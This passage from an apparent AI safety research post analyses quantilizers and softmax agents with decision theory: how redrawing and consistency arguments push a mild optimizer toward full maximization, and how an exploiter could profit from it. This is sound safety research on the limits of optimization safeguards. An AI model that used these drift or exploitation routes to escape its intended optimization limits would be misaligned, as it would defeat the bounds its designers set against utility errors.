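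A redraw can also change the odds when the agent chooses from a shortlist. In one of Echenique and Saito's models, the agent drops any option whose weight is too small compared with the largest weight on the menu. Suppose Alice's weights are 4 for wine, 2 for beer and 1 for soda, and she drops an option if another has more than three times its weight. From all three drinks, she chooses wine with probability 2/3 and beer with probability 1/3. If she draws beer, she walks to a shop that sells only beer and soda. Soda stays on her shortlist there because the shop has no wine. If she chooses again, she takes soda with probability 1/3, so the redraw raises her overall chance of soda from 0 to 1/9.

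If soda were excluded permanently, a redraw would leave Alice's odds unchanged, but they would be undefined in a shop that sold only soda. A quantilizer that used its first odds as fixed weights would have the same problem if an accident left only plans that its first cut had rejected, because its formula would divide zero by zero.

### Putting a choice together from smaller choices

Economists have also asked whether an agent can build its choice from a large menu out of choices from smaller ones. Plott (1973) studied a condition called *path independence*. An agent that meets it can split the menu in two, choose from each part, then choose between the two winners, and get the same result as if it had chosen from the whole menu at once. A maximizer meets the condition, since the best option overall is also the best in its part.

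For random choice, researchers have applied the condition to averages. Suppose the options are things that one can average, such as lotteries or shopping baskets, and let $\rho(M)$ be the average of the options on menu $M$, weighted by the agent's probabilities. Plott's condition then requires

$$\rho(A\cup B)=\rho\bigl(\{\rho(A),\rho(B)\}\bigr)$$

for any two menus $A$ and $B$ with no option in common.

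According to Ahn and colleagues, both Kalai and Megiddo, in *Path Independent Choices* (1978; journal version 1980), and Machina and Parks, in *On Path Independent Randomized Choice* (1981), showed that no continuous rule can satisfy this version. A continuous rule is one whose average changes only slightly when the options change slightly. Kalai and Megiddo's theorem also implies that some menus of several options have the same average choice as just two of their options, which can't happen on every menu if every option counts. According to *Choice, hull, continuity and fidelity* (1988), the impossibility disappears if the rule may return a set instead of a single average.

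*Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a short proof that Luce's rule with continuous weights cannot satisfy Plott's condition. Take three options $x$, $y$ and $z$. On the full menu, $x$ and $y$ together have weight $w(x)+w(y)$. Plott's condition replaces them with their average, which must therefore have the same weight. As $y$ approaches $x$, the average does too, so by continuity its weight should approach $w(x)$. But $w(x)+w(y)$ approaches $2w(x)$, which is a contradiction because $w(x)$ is positive.

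The softmax agent that treats A as a single plan worth 11.42 makes a related mistake. That number is the average value of the A plans, and it doesn't reflect their total weight.

The 2018 paper drops this requirement. Its *partial path independence* requires only that $\rho(A\cup B)$ lie between $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$, and its position may depend on the contents of each menu. Ahn and colleagues show that if a rule also gives every option a positive probability and satisfies a limited form of continuity, its average choices must come from Luce's rule with continuous weights. The converse also holds. They credit Hamze with a later proof that, without the continuity condition, the choices must still come from Luce's rule, but the weights may be discontinuous.

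The weaker condition resembles the fact that the average height of a school's students is the average of the class averages, weighted by class size. But many random rules fail the condition, including rules under which the agent picks a utility function at random and then maximizes it.

The theorem doesn't apply to the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives some options zero probability. The theorem also requires a rich supply of options that vary in at least two dimensions, so twenty plans with fixed utilities would not be enough to single out Luce's rule. For an agent that redraws, the direct argument from conditional probabilities is simpler and doesn't require averages or continuity.

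### Duplicate options

The main objection to Luce's axiom concerns near-copies. The economist Gérard Debreu illustrated it with two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and a suite by Debussy, but later writers usually use buses. Suppose a traveller chooses between a blue bus and a taxi with equal probability. If a red bus also becomes available, it seems reasonable to still choose the taxi half of the time and split the other half between the buses. Luce's axiom requires the blue bus and the taxi to remain equally likely, so if the traveller doesn't care about colour, each of the three gets probability 1/3. Adding the red bus therefore lowers the probability of taking the taxi from 1/2 to 1/3.

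Under the more reasonable rule, however, a redraw can change the probabilities. Suppose the blue bus and the taxi leave from one stop and the red bus from another. The traveller's first draw, from all three options, leads to the first stop with probability 3/4. The traveller draws again there and takes the taxi with probability 1/2, so the overall probability of a taxi falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Under Luce's rule, it would stay at 1/3.

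A base distribution can solve much of this problem for an artificial agent. If a designer lists the good B plan twice, under slightly different descriptions, and the two entries share its original base probability of 5%, the softmax agent carries out that plan as often as before. If each entry counts as a full plan, so that all 21 entries are equally likely, the probability of carrying it out rises from 0.125 to 0.222. A base distribution should divide the probability correctly if it reflects how often humans carry out each plan, but not if it treats every description alike. A quantilizer depends on the base distribution in the same way, since the copies also count toward its cut.

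### Softmax in a random world

When chance affects the results, an agent's choice probabilities depend on whether it applies the exponential weights to complete courses of events, to policies or to one action at a time. Take the earlier choice between a certain 8 and a coin flip between 0 and 10, where the base distribution gives the two options equal probability. If the agent weights complete courses of events, the certain 8 gets $\tfrac12\times 2^8=128$, winning the flip gets $\tfrac14\times 2^{10}=256$ and losing it gets $\tfrac14$. An agent that chose in proportion to these totals would take the flip about twice as often as the certain 8, even though the flip averages only 5. The weights also change the coin's odds, as if it landed on the winning side 99.9% of the time.

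Weighting policies by their average utility avoids this mistake but doesn't make the agent consistent. One of the earlier courier's five detours is worth 10 and the others nothing, but the courier needs a detour only on the one day in ten when the bridge is shut. The good detour therefore adds only 1 to a policy's average utility, and softmax over policies picks it with probability $2/(2+4)=1/3$. If the courier chooses again on a day when the bridge is shut, the good detour is worth the full 10, and softmax picks it with probability $2^{10}/(2^{10}+4)\approx 0.996$.

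The courier needs to work backwards instead. Write $V(h)$ for the value of being at point $h$, with $V$ equal to the final utility at the end of the task. At a chance event, $V(h)$ is the ordinary average of the values that may follow. Where the agent acts,

$$V(h)=\log_2\sum_x p(x\mid h)\,2^{V(hx)},\qquad \pi(x\mid h)=p(x\mid h)\,2^{V(hx)-V(h)},$$

where $hx$ is the point reached by taking action $x$. The coin flip then has a value of 5, so the agent takes the certain 8 eight times as often. The courier picks the good detour with probability 0.996 from the start, and has no reason to change this when the bridge is shut. If chance plays no part, the formulas give the same odds as drawing a complete plan.

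These odds are optimal for an agent that maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. At each step, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's odds for its next action from the base odds, with each bit counting as one unit of utility. The bridge is shut only one day in ten, so the choice of detour affects utility, and incurs a penalty, only one day in ten. Both terms shrink by the same factor, so the rarity of the closure doesn't change the best odds for the detour. An agent that weights policies incurs the full penalty for its choice of detour every day.

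*Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2014) studies a penalty of this kind. At each step, the agent's loss is a term for its current state plus the divergence between its probabilities for the next state and some default probabilities. In one application, the agent moves around a network to follow a target, and the default is a random walk. The penalty is infinite if the agent gives any probability to a move that the default never makes, so the agent, like a quantilizer, never makes such a move. It sets the probabilities of the next state directly, so it faces no randomness that it can't control.

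Guan and colleagues also let the costs of the states change unpredictably, and the agent learns each cost only after moving. It works out a new policy at the start of each phase, and the phases get longer over time. These revisions respond to newly observed costs, much as the courier responds to the closed bridge, so they are not a sign of dynamic inconsistency.

### A penalty or a budget

A penalty with a fixed weight per bit keeps the agent consistent because the bits add up over the steps. In the twenty-plan example, the softmax agent's choice between A and B adds 0.45 bits, and its later choices add 2.09 bits on average, for a total of 2.55 after rounding. Once the agent has taken A, the 0.45 bits are the same whatever it does next. Solving the rest of the task with the same weight therefore gives the same probabilities for the remaining steps as the agent chose at the start.

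Penalizing amplification at a fixed rate did not keep the agent consistent, because increases in a plan's probability multiply from step to step. The divergence instead averages the logarithms of these increases. Logarithms turn products into sums, so earlier increases don't change the penalty for later ones.

A designer might prefer to set a limit, for example by telling the agent to maximize expected utility while staying within 2.55 bits of the base distribution. At the start, the best probabilities are the same softmax probabilities as before, but they change if the agent gets a fresh 2.55 bits after its first action. The original probabilities used only 1.93 bits after A, so the agent can use the extra bits to raise the probability of the best plan, worth 12, from 0.571 to 0.826. After B, they used 3.22 bits, which exceeds the new limit, so the probability of the good B plan falls from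 0.991 to 0.902. Counting both first actions, the probability that the agent completes the plan worth 12 rises from 0.499 to 0.722.

Subtracting the 0.45 bits already used isn't enough, because this would leave 2.09 bits after either action, while the agent needs a budget of 1.93 bits after A and 3.22 bits after B. A quantilizer's fraction is also a budget, equal to 2.32 bits at $q=0.2$, and needs the same kind of adjustment. Using the remaining fraction makes that adjustment.

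### What the softmax rule gives up

The quantilizer amplifies a plan's probability by at most $1/q$, but the softmax rule has no comparable limit. If the best plan were worth 20 instead of 12, the softmax agent would choose it with probability 0.996, an amplification of 19.9 out of a possible 20. The quantilizer's probabilities would stay the same. The softmax agent is therefore much more exposed to an error in the utility function that greatly exaggerates the value of one plan.

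Limiting the divergence doesn't solve this problem, because the divergence is an average, so a single plan can have a very high ratio without raising it much. With a million equally likely plans, an agent could put 10% of its probability on one plan and spread the rest evenly over the others. Its distribution would diverge from the base distribution by only about 1.5 bits, but that one plan would be 100,000 times as likely as before. A quantilizer with $q=0.2$ diverges more, by 2.32 bits, but makes no plan more than five times as likely.

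The table compares the rules in the twenty-plan example. At a cost rate of 0.5, the softmax agent's best temperature gives each plan a weight of about 1.53 raised to the power of its utility.

| Agent | Expected utility | Amplification | Guaranteed value at cost rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q=0.2$, keeps its draw | 10.75 | 5 | 8.25 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.2$, redraws | 9.875 | 7.5 | 6.125 |
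| Softmax, weights of 2 to the power of utility | 11.23 | 9.98 | 6.24 |
| Softmax, best temperature | 10.63 | 7.64 | 6.81 |

Even at its best temperature, the softmax agent has lower expected utility and higher amplification than the quantilizer that keeps its draw. But it does better than the quantilizer that redraws and the sophisticated quantilizer, whose guaranteed value was 6.5. A designer who can't prevent redraws might therefore prefer softmax here, if they can choose a good temperature in advance.

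Other Luce rules can do better in a particular task. If the designer knew that 10 was the right threshold, the agent could give weight 1 to every plan worth at least 10 and weight 0.001 to every other plan. Its guaranteed value would be 8.22, and redraws would leave its odds unchanged. But in a task where only one of the twenty plans was worth 10 or more, the same weights would give that plan a probability of 0.98 and an amplification of almost 20.

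A Luce rule can also stay within the $1/q$ limit in every task, but this greatly lowers its expected utility. Suppose a plan's weight is its base probability times a factor that depends on its utility. The plan's amplification is its factor divided by the average factor on the menu, and when good plans are very rare, this average is close to the lowest factor. The highest factor can therefore be at most $1/q$ times the lowest. With $q=0.2$, the best such rule for the twenty plans gives the four good ones a factor of 5 and the others a factor of 1. It chooses a worthless plan 44% of the time, and its expected utility is 5.97, compared with 10.75 for a quantilizer that remembers its draw.

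## How far redrawing and consistency push toward full maximization

A quantilizer could turn into a maximizer for two separate reasons. First, every new cut selects again, and enough selection leaves only the best plan. Second, according to an argument about rationality, an agent that behaves consistently in every possible situation must maximize expected utility.

### Ten yes-or-no steps

Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no steps, and a human would be equally likely to answer yes or no at each step. The 1,024 possible plans are then equally likely under the base distribution. Let a plan's utility be the binary number formed by its ten answers, with yes as 1 and no as 0. A yes at the first step adds 512 to the utility, a yes at the second adds 256, and so on down to 1 at the last.

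With $q=1/2$, a single draw picks one of the best 512 plans. All of them begin with yes, and the agent completes the best one once in 512 runs on average. If the agent redraws after its first yes, it keeps the best half of the 512 plans still open, which are those with a second yes. The next cut fixes the third step in the same way. With a cut before every step, the agent answers yes ten times in every run. Its amplification rises from 2 to 1,024, the most that ten cuts at 1/2 can produce.

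If the order is reversed, so that the first step adds 1 and the last adds 512, the first cut keeps the plans that end in yes and leaves the other nine answers open. Every later cut also keeps the plans that end in yes. The agent therefore answers the first nine steps at random and the last with yes, exactly as it would after a single draw.

When the steps have the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 in some other order, the agent is certain to answer yes only at a step worth more than every later step. If the order is random, the last step always meets this condition, the one before it does so half of the time, the one before that a third of the time, and so on, so the number of certain yeses averages $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{10}\approx 2.9$. If instead every step adds 1, the agent says yes with probability 0.62 at the first step, rising gradually to 1 at the last. It averages 7.1 yeses,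 compared with 6.2 after a single draw.

| How the steps count | Best plan after a single draw | Best plan with a cut before every step | Divergence from the base distribution with repeated cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step most, last step least | 1 in 512 | Every time | 10 bits |
| Random order, on average | 1 in 512 | 1 in 93 | 2.9 bits |
| All steps equally | 1 in 512 | 1 in 35 | 1.9 bits |
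| Last step most, first step least | 1 in 512 | 1 in 512 | 1 bit |

As in the earlier task with 125 plans, how far redrawing pushes the agent toward maximization depends on how early its actions determine the utility. Redrawing can even make the best plan less likely. If the plans worth 12 and 10 are swapped in the twenty-plan example, the best plan begins with B, and a redraw at 0.2 lowers its probability from 1/4 to 1/8.

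The order of the steps protects only an agent that doesn't foresee its redraws. A sophisticated agent does foresee them, and works backwards from the last step. There it has two options, so drawing from the better half means picking the better one. Because it can predict that choice, the step before also has only two possible results, and it again picks the better one. By the time it has worked back to the first step, it has settled on the best plan, whichever step counts most.

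### What a cut is worth in bits

We can also compare a quantilizer to an optimizer that chooses from a short list of plans. Suppose someone samples the list from the base distribution, and the optimizer picks a plan by giving its position on the list. With $n$ bits it can pick the best of $2^n$ plans. On average, a fraction $1/(N+1)$ of the base distribution is better than the best of $N$ sampled plans, and a fraction $q/2$ is better than a quantilizer's plan. These fractions are equal when $N=2/q-1$. With $q=1/2$ the list needs three plans, and in the ten-step task the best of three random plans has an expected utility of 767.5, the same as the quantilizer's. With $q=1/8$ the list needs fifteen plans, and picking one takes 3.9 bits. A quantilizer is about as selective as an optimizer with $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of choice, or at most one bit more.

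Each new cut can add another $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 3 bits when $q=1/8$. If the best plan has a base probability of one in a trillion, making it certain takes about 40 bits, so an agent with $q=1/8$ needs at least fourteen cuts. An agent that redraws after every action can make that many cuts in a long task.

But the bits add up only if each one affects the next action. When the last of the ten steps counts most, each cut uses its bit to select that step, and the agent discards that selection when it draws again. Only the final cut's bit affects what the agent does. The number of cuts therefore gives an upper limit on the drift but not its actual size.

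We also can't infer much about safety from the comparison with a limited optimizer. If someone samples a fresh list of $N$ plans for every run, a plan can't be chosen more than $N$ times as often as under the base distribution, because it has to be on the list first. If the list is always the same, the optimizer picks the same plan in every run, and nothing limits the harm if that plan is bad. Similarly, a limit on the length of a plan's description might not exclude "build a maximizer and let it do the job", which is short, whereas a quantilizer that draws once would hardly ever choose this plan.

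### Hammond's argument

The arguments that a rational agent must maximize expected utility don't depend on the order of the steps. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, summarizes the usual argument that a rational agent must do so because anyone can exploit an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, reached the same conclusion without relying on exploitation.

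His theorem is about decision trees, in which some branches are the agent's choices and others are chance events. A decision rule names one or more acceptable options at every choice in every tree. Grilo's (2026) post, also titled *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives the premises in plain language in a summary that Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond endorsed.

- *Only results matter.* If two trees put the same consequences within reach, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, however the branches are arranged. Hammond calls this consequentialism.
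- *The past doesn't matter.* At every choice, the rule must recommend what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Hammond calls this consistency, but it is what Benjamin demanded of his mother, and Machina's dispute with consequentialism is mainly about this requirement.
- *Every tree counts.* The rule must cover every finite tree that anyone could construct from the given consequences.
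- *No jumps.* A small change in the odds can't suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

Hammond's first three premises imply a ranking of all prospects that has no gaps or cycles and satisfies the *independence axiom*, under which mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Adding the fourth premise implies that the agent must maximize expected utility. A further premise extends the result to events without specified probabilities.

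Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give the central step with two small decision trees, which we fill in with plans from the twenty-plan example. In the smaller tree, the agent chooses between the plan worth 12 and the A plan worth 10. The larger tree starts with a coin flip. After heads, the agent must carry out the plan worth 12, and after tails, it faces the same choice as in the smaller tree.

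Suppose the agent picks the plan worth 12 in the small tree. If the past doesn't matter, it also picks that plan after tails. From the start of the larger tree, this amounts to choosing the plan worth 12 for certain over an even chance of either plan. If its behaviour always reflects a single ranking of lotteries, it must rank the certain plan above the even chance. The same reasoning works for any two prospects and any third one mixed in, and this general result is the independence axiom.

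A quantilizer's ranking of lotteries breaks this axiom. At a cost rate of 0.5, the plan worth 12 has a guaranteed value of 2 and the plan worth 10 has one of 0, so the agent prefers the first in the small tree. But an even chance of either plan has a guaranteed value of $11-0.5\times 10=6$, so at the start of the larger tree the agent wants to carry out the plan worth 10 after tails.

### Which premise has to go

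An agent that redraws with a fixed $q$ meets the requirement that the past doesn't matter, since it looks only at the plans still open, but it violates the requirement that only results matter. In the ten-step task, the agent can reach the same 1,024 plans whether it makes one choice or ten. With one choice it gets a random plan from the best half, but with ten it can get the best plan every time, so whoever divides the task into steps partly decides the result.

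Such an agent is consistent in Hammond's sense, even though it doesn't do what it planned. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) regards a change of plan as irrelevant in itself, because his theorem restricts only what the agent actually does at each point.

An agent that keeps its draw, by contrast, chooses one lottery over complete plans, and the arrangement of the steps doesn't change that lottery. So it has to reject Hammond's premise that the past doesn't matter. Suppose one agent has taken action A after drawing from all twenty plans, while another begins at that point with only the ten A plans and the same $q=0.2$. They have the same options, utilities and doubts, but the first agent may carry out the plan worth 10 and the second never will. A defender of Hammond's premise can reasonably ask what fact about the world justifies the difference.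 The only answer is that the first agent's choice is part of a lottery over all twenty plans, which the designer chose as a whole.

This denial also has a practical drawback. Etchart-Vincent points out that a resolute agent can't use backward induction, so it may have to compare an enormous number of complete strategies. This drawback is smaller for a quantilizer that tracks its remaining fraction.

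In a later paper, Hammond recasts the argument in terms of avoidable regret. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for \$2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed for another \$93.85, because the difference seems trifling beside the price. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend \$93.85 on a radio. Hammond distinguishes regret over a mistake like this, which the man could have foreseen, from regret over bad luck.

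Judged by the written utility alone, the agent that carries out the plan worth 10 while the plan worth 12 is open makes the same kind of mistake as the man who overpays for the radio. But the man overpays by his own valuation, whereas the quantilizer's valuation includes costs that the written utility omits. Under the worst costs in the earlier game, both plans are worth 8.25, so the agent loses nothing by keeping to the plan worth 10.

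Someone could also accept Hammond's first two premises and reject a background assumption. As Etchart-Vincent restates the theorem, it requires the agent to treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to the single lottery that results from multiplying the probabilities. The economist Uzi Segal developed a theory without this assumption, but it wouldn't suit a quantilizer, because unseen harm depends on how often the agent completes each plan, and we find this by multiplying the probabilities. An agent that judged the amplification at each stage separately would ignore the compounding that breaks the $1/q$ bound.

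### Weaker requirements

Dekel and colleagues list results from economics on how much different consistency requirements restrict an agent's preferences, ranging from no restriction at all to expected utility. In Machina's result, an agent that may take past risks into account can carry out whatever lottery it liked best at the start, so consistency alone doesn't rule out any preferences.

Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, asks which preferences protect an agent from a sequence of offers that leaves it with a clearly worse prospect. If the agent begins with a fixed sum of money, its preferences need only be *quasi-convex*, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them. The argument supports full expected utility only if the starting sum is random and the person making the offers can observe its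 outcome. Green therefore considers his argument strong support for quasi-convexity, but only qualified support for the independence axiom.

Gul and Lantto look for a compromise between Hammond and Machina. Machina allows a past risk to affect a choice because the agent may be disappointed or relieved by the outcome. But if one of the agent's original best options is still available and nothing new has been added, the agent has no reason for disappointment, because it can still have what it wanted, and none for relief, because its options haven't improved. Gul and Lantto therefore require that this option still be acceptable.

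They show that this requirement is equivalent to *betweenness* if the agent is consistent, meaning it has a single ranking, and that ranking is continuous and favours better prizes. Under betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Its preferences don't have to satisfy the independence axiom.

The same condition is also equivalent to being able to solve each branch of a tree separately. Gul and Lantto give the example of a commuter who has two equally good strategies that are better than any others. One is to drive if it rains and bike if it's sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it's sunny should then be just as good.

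A quantilizer fails this test. Suppose it sees a coin land and then has to choose between the A plan worth 10 and the B plan worth 10. At a cost rate of 0.5, taking the A plan after heads and the B plan after tails has a guaranteed value of 5, and so does the reverse. But combining the first strategy's choice after heads with the second's choice after tails means taking the A plan every time, which has a guaranteed value of 0. The choice after heads is good only because the quantilizer would make a different choice after tails.

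| Result | What it requires | Preferences it leaves | Does a quantilizer's ranking qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina | The agent follows one ranking of lotteries, and past risks may count | Any | Yes |
| Green | Offers can't lead the agent from a fixed sum to a clearly worse prospect | A mixture is never better than both its parts | No |
| Gul and Lantto | An original best option stays acceptable if no new options appear | Mixing equally good lotteries makes no difference | No |
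| Hammond | Only results matter, the past doesn't, and there are no jumps | Expected utility | No |

Dekel and colleagues place a result by Karni and Safra with Hammond's, because it also leaves only expected utility.

Gul and Lantto acknowledge that the mother with one treat violates even their weaker requirement. They set her case aside because her preference seems to come from concern for fairness when a prize can't be divided, which they consider less relevant to rational choice under uncertainty. This exemption doesn't cover the quantilizer, because it draws at random for insurance, not fairness. Defending it requires Machina's argument that past risks still count.

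### A consistent agent that doesn't take the best plan

Hammond's theorem alone doesn't show that a consistent agent will fully maximize the utility function its designer wrote. That conclusion needs a further argument. An agent with an additive penalty for departing from the base policy is a good test of that argument. As the discussion of softmax showed, redrawing doesn't change this agent's odds as long as the penalty per bit of divergence is the same at every step.

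Suppose this agent faces the ten-step task with a penalty of 100 units of utility per bit. Because the values of the steps add up, its probability of answering yes at each step depends only on that step's value. This probability is 0.97 for the step worth 512, 0.71 for the step worth 128, and barely more than 0.5 for the step worth 1. The agent's expected utility is 880, compared with 1,023 for a maximizer, and it completes the best plan about once in 145 runs. These figures don't depend on the order of the steps or how often the agent redraws.

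The agent is therefore consistent and stays well short of full maximization. Lowering the penalty brings it closer, and at one unit per bit it completes the best plan half of the time. The designer sets the distance from full maximization through the penalty, and consistency doesn't reduce it. However, the penalty puts no fixed limit on amplification. The example therefore shows that an agent can be consistent without fully maximizing, but not that every consistent alternative is safe.

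### "It maximizes something else"

A defender of Hammond can reply that this agent is still a maximizer, whose real utility is the written utility minus the penalty. Judging that reply requires checking how the agent fits Hammond's premises.

If consequences are just completed plans, the agent violates the requirement that only results matter, because its choice also depends on how often a human would choose each plan. Suppose it chooses between plans worth 12 and 10 at a penalty of one unit per bit. The agent takes the better plan 80% of the time if a human would choose either with equal probability, but only 31% of the time if a human would choose the better plan one time in ten.

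But as Grilo explains, Hammond's framework requires the consequences to include anything that ought to affect a decision, even the decision process itself. We can therefore model an agent that sets the odds of its actions at each step, incurs a penalty for those odds, and leaves the choice of action to chance. Its final consequence is the plan's utility minus the penalties. The agent maximizes the expected value of this difference, and the theorem applies to it.

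The reply is therefore correct, and the penalty agent is no counterexample to the theorem. But it still doesn't follow that the agent will take the best plan by the written utility, which is the conclusion that matters to a designer worried about what the written utility omits. In a comment on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni makes a related point about such results: being able to represent an agent's behaviour as maximization doesn't tell us how the agent should make its decisions.

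Using the same reply to turn any agent into a maximizer, including a quantilizer that keeps its draw, conflicts with the requirement that every tree counts. For the quantilizer, we would have to count "the plan worth 10, carried out because the agent drew it" as a different consequence from the plan worth 10 alone. Hammond's proof must be free to put any consequence at the end of any path, so it would need trees in which the agent never drew anything but carries out the plan because it drew it. A fee causes no such conflict, because an agent can end up with a net amount of 7 along any path.

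We also can't turn amplification into a penalty for each step. The divergence is an average over the plans the agent might follow, so each plan can carry its own share of the penalty. But amplification depends only on the most amplified plan, which the agent may have already ruled out.

With a fixed fraction, we can't treat a quantilizer's draw as only breaking ties among acceptable plans. Hammond's rule allows several acceptable options, which on this reading would be all the plans inside the cut. But his proof shows that an option acceptable on a large menu must be at least as good as each of the others when the agent compares them in pairs. The A plan worth 10 is acceptable when all twenty plans are open, but if the only options are that plan and the one worth 12, a cut at 0.2 accepts only the plan worth 12.

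The reading works if the threshold is fixed. An agent that treats every plan worth at least 10 as equally good, and every other plan as equally bad, maximizes a utility function with only two values. It can satisfy all of Hammond's premises and still draw each of the four good plans with probability 1/4. But it would also satisfy them if it always took the plan worth 12, because the premises don't restrict how an agent chooses among equally good options. Amplification is 5 in the first case and 20 in the second, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

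## Whether an exploiter can profit

Hammond's theorem doesn't depend on anyone losing money, but the better-known argument for expected utility does. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at \$5,000 to an associate professorship at \$5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at \$6,000, but also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays so much more. The dean charges \$20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, a candidate who started with the full professorship has it again but is \$60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

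The candidate has become a *money pump*. For Gustafsson, this means that an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which offers were coming. He requires this knowledge because even a perfectly rational agent can lose money to someone who knows more.

The dean's scheme works only if preferences run in a circle. A quantilizer ranks plans by a number, so the ranking has no circles. An exploiter would have to profit from the change in the quantilizer's odds when it redraws.

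Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as a loss. A *sure loss* leaves the agent worse off however its draws turn out. If the candidate took each preferred contract only 80% of the time, the dean would complete three swaps in a row in about half of all attempts, but would still make money on average. An average loss is weaker evidence that something is wrong with the agent, since people who insure their houses usually lose money on average too.

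### Selling commitment, then release

In the twenty-plan example with four good plans, one of the two things an exploiter can sell is a device that holds the agent to its draw. Suppose one unit of money is worth one unit of utility and the cost rate is 0.5. Before its first action, an agent that will redraw at $q=0.2$ has a guaranteed value of 6.125, compared with 8.25 if it kept its draw. If it judges offers by guaranteed value, it will pay up to 2.125 for the device, so it accepts the exploiter's price of 2.

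The agent then draws the A plan worth 10 and takes action A. A new cut would give it the plan worth 12 or the plan worth 11, which average 11.5. If it now judges offers by the expected utility of the plans still available, it will pay up to 1.5 to have the device removed. The exploiter charges 1.4. The agent has now paid 3.4 in total, and it makes the same cut it would have made if it had never met the exploiter.

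This happens in only one run in four. An agent that holds the plan worth 12 would lose from a new cut, and one that holds the plan worth 11 would gain only 0.5, less than the price. After B, a new cut yields 5 on average, so the agent keeps its good plan.

| First draw | Average result with the exploiter, after fees | Average result without the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| A, worth 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
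| A, worth 11 | 9 | 11.5 |
| A, worth 10 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| B, worth 10 | 8 | 5 |
| All four | 8.775 | 9.875 |

The exploiter collects 2.35 per run on average, but the agent is only 1.1 worse off. The other 1.25 is the benefit of the device, which stops the agent from giving up its good B plan half of the time. Amplification is 7.5 with or without the exploiter, so guaranteed value also falls by 1.1. The agent's loss is an average, and it gains in runs where it draws the B plan.

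The agent loses because it judges the two offers by different standards. If it judged both by expected utility, it would pay at most 0.875 for the device, since keeping the draw raises its expected utility from 9.875 to 10.75. It would still pay up to 1.5 for release when it held the A plan worth 10. At these maximum prices, the fees would average 1.25, which equals the agent's average gain from the two trades, so it would break even.

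Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a similar thing can happen to a married couple. Suppose the wife prefers $y$ to $x$ and $x$ to $z$, while the husband prefers $z$ to $y$. If they own everything jointly, an exploiter can charge the wife to swap $x$ for $y$, the husband to swap $y$ for $z$, and the wife to swap $z$ for $x$. Neither has circular preferences, and each may know exactly what is going on.

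### Raiffa's urn

An older argument of the same form uses Raiffa's urn. An orange ball pays a fixed prize, and a white ball offers a choice between a certain \$1 million and a gamble on \$5 million. In Lotito's account, the person announces at 8:55 what they would choose after a white ball, draws at 9:00, and chooses at 9:05 if the ball is white.

Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9:05 would depend on what the orange prize would have been, and whether the announcement at 8:55 would differ from the choice at 9:05. Someone who answers no to both must announce the same choice whatever the orange prize is, as the independence axiom requires. But as we saw, many people would choose the gamble when the orange prize is nothing and not when it is \$1 million. If they ignore the orange prize at 9:05, their choice will differ from their announcement in one of the two cases.

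Both questions apply to the quantilizer if the B plans take the place of the orange prize. Suppose three of the worthless B plans were worth 13 instead. The first cut would then keep those three and the plan worth 12, so an agent that kept its original odds would always carry out the plan worth 12 after taking A. With the original B plans, it is equally likely to carry out any of the three good A plans. Its behaviour after A depends on plans that it can no longer reach. In both cases, a redraw gives the plans worth 12 and 11 half of the probability each, which isn't what the agent intended at the start.

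Nobody loses money in Raiffa's example. To add a loss, suppose that the orange prize is nothing and that the person would take the certain million at 9:05. An exploiter could charge them at 8:55 to make the gamble binding, then charge them again at 9:05 to cancel it. The exploiter would collect the second fee only when the ball is white, which happens 11 times in 100. According to Gul and Lantto, Raiffa was among several writers who suggested that people who violate the axiom can end up "making book against themselves". Machina again replied that the argument assumes consequentialism.

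### Would a quantilizer pay at all?

So far the agent has compared its prospects with and without the device. A bare quantilizer instead ranks complete plans. The device doesn't raise the utility of any plan, so buying it only lowers a plan's utility by 2.

The agent may still buy the device, but only because humans sometimes would. Suppose humans would buy it one time in a hundred, whichever plan they then chose. After the fee, the four good plans are worth between 8 and 10, which is more than the worthless ones. The best fifth of the base distribution therefore consists of the good plans, with and without the purchase, in the proportions that a human would choose them, so the quantilizer buys the device in one run in a hundred.

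The release would be even harder to sell. Suppose that a human held to the A plan worth 10 would pay for release one time in a hundred, and would then pick one of the ten A plans at random. After the fee of 1.4, paying leaves the buyer with more than 10 only if the new plan is the one worth 12. The base probability of paying and then picking that plan is 0.001. A cut at 0.2 raises it to 0.005, so the exploiter would make one sale in 200 offers on average.

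The pump therefore works against a quantilizer only if someone has added a procedure that prices lotteries. A designer might have good reason to add one, such as letting the agent choose its own $q$ or decide when a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Even then, the exploiter needs to know a good deal about the agent, including how much it will pay for release (1.4 but not 1.6) and when it will switch standards. The exploiter must also control a device that the agent can't remove itself. Someone with this much access to an artificial agent could probably take more from it by lying about what the plans are worth.

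### What foresight prevents

A candidate who reasons backwards can avoid being exploited by the dean. They know they would accept the third swap if they reached it, so accepting the second would leave them with their original contract and \$60 poorer. They therefore accept the first swap and refuse the second, which gets them the assistant professorship for \$20. They prefer this to keeping their original contract.

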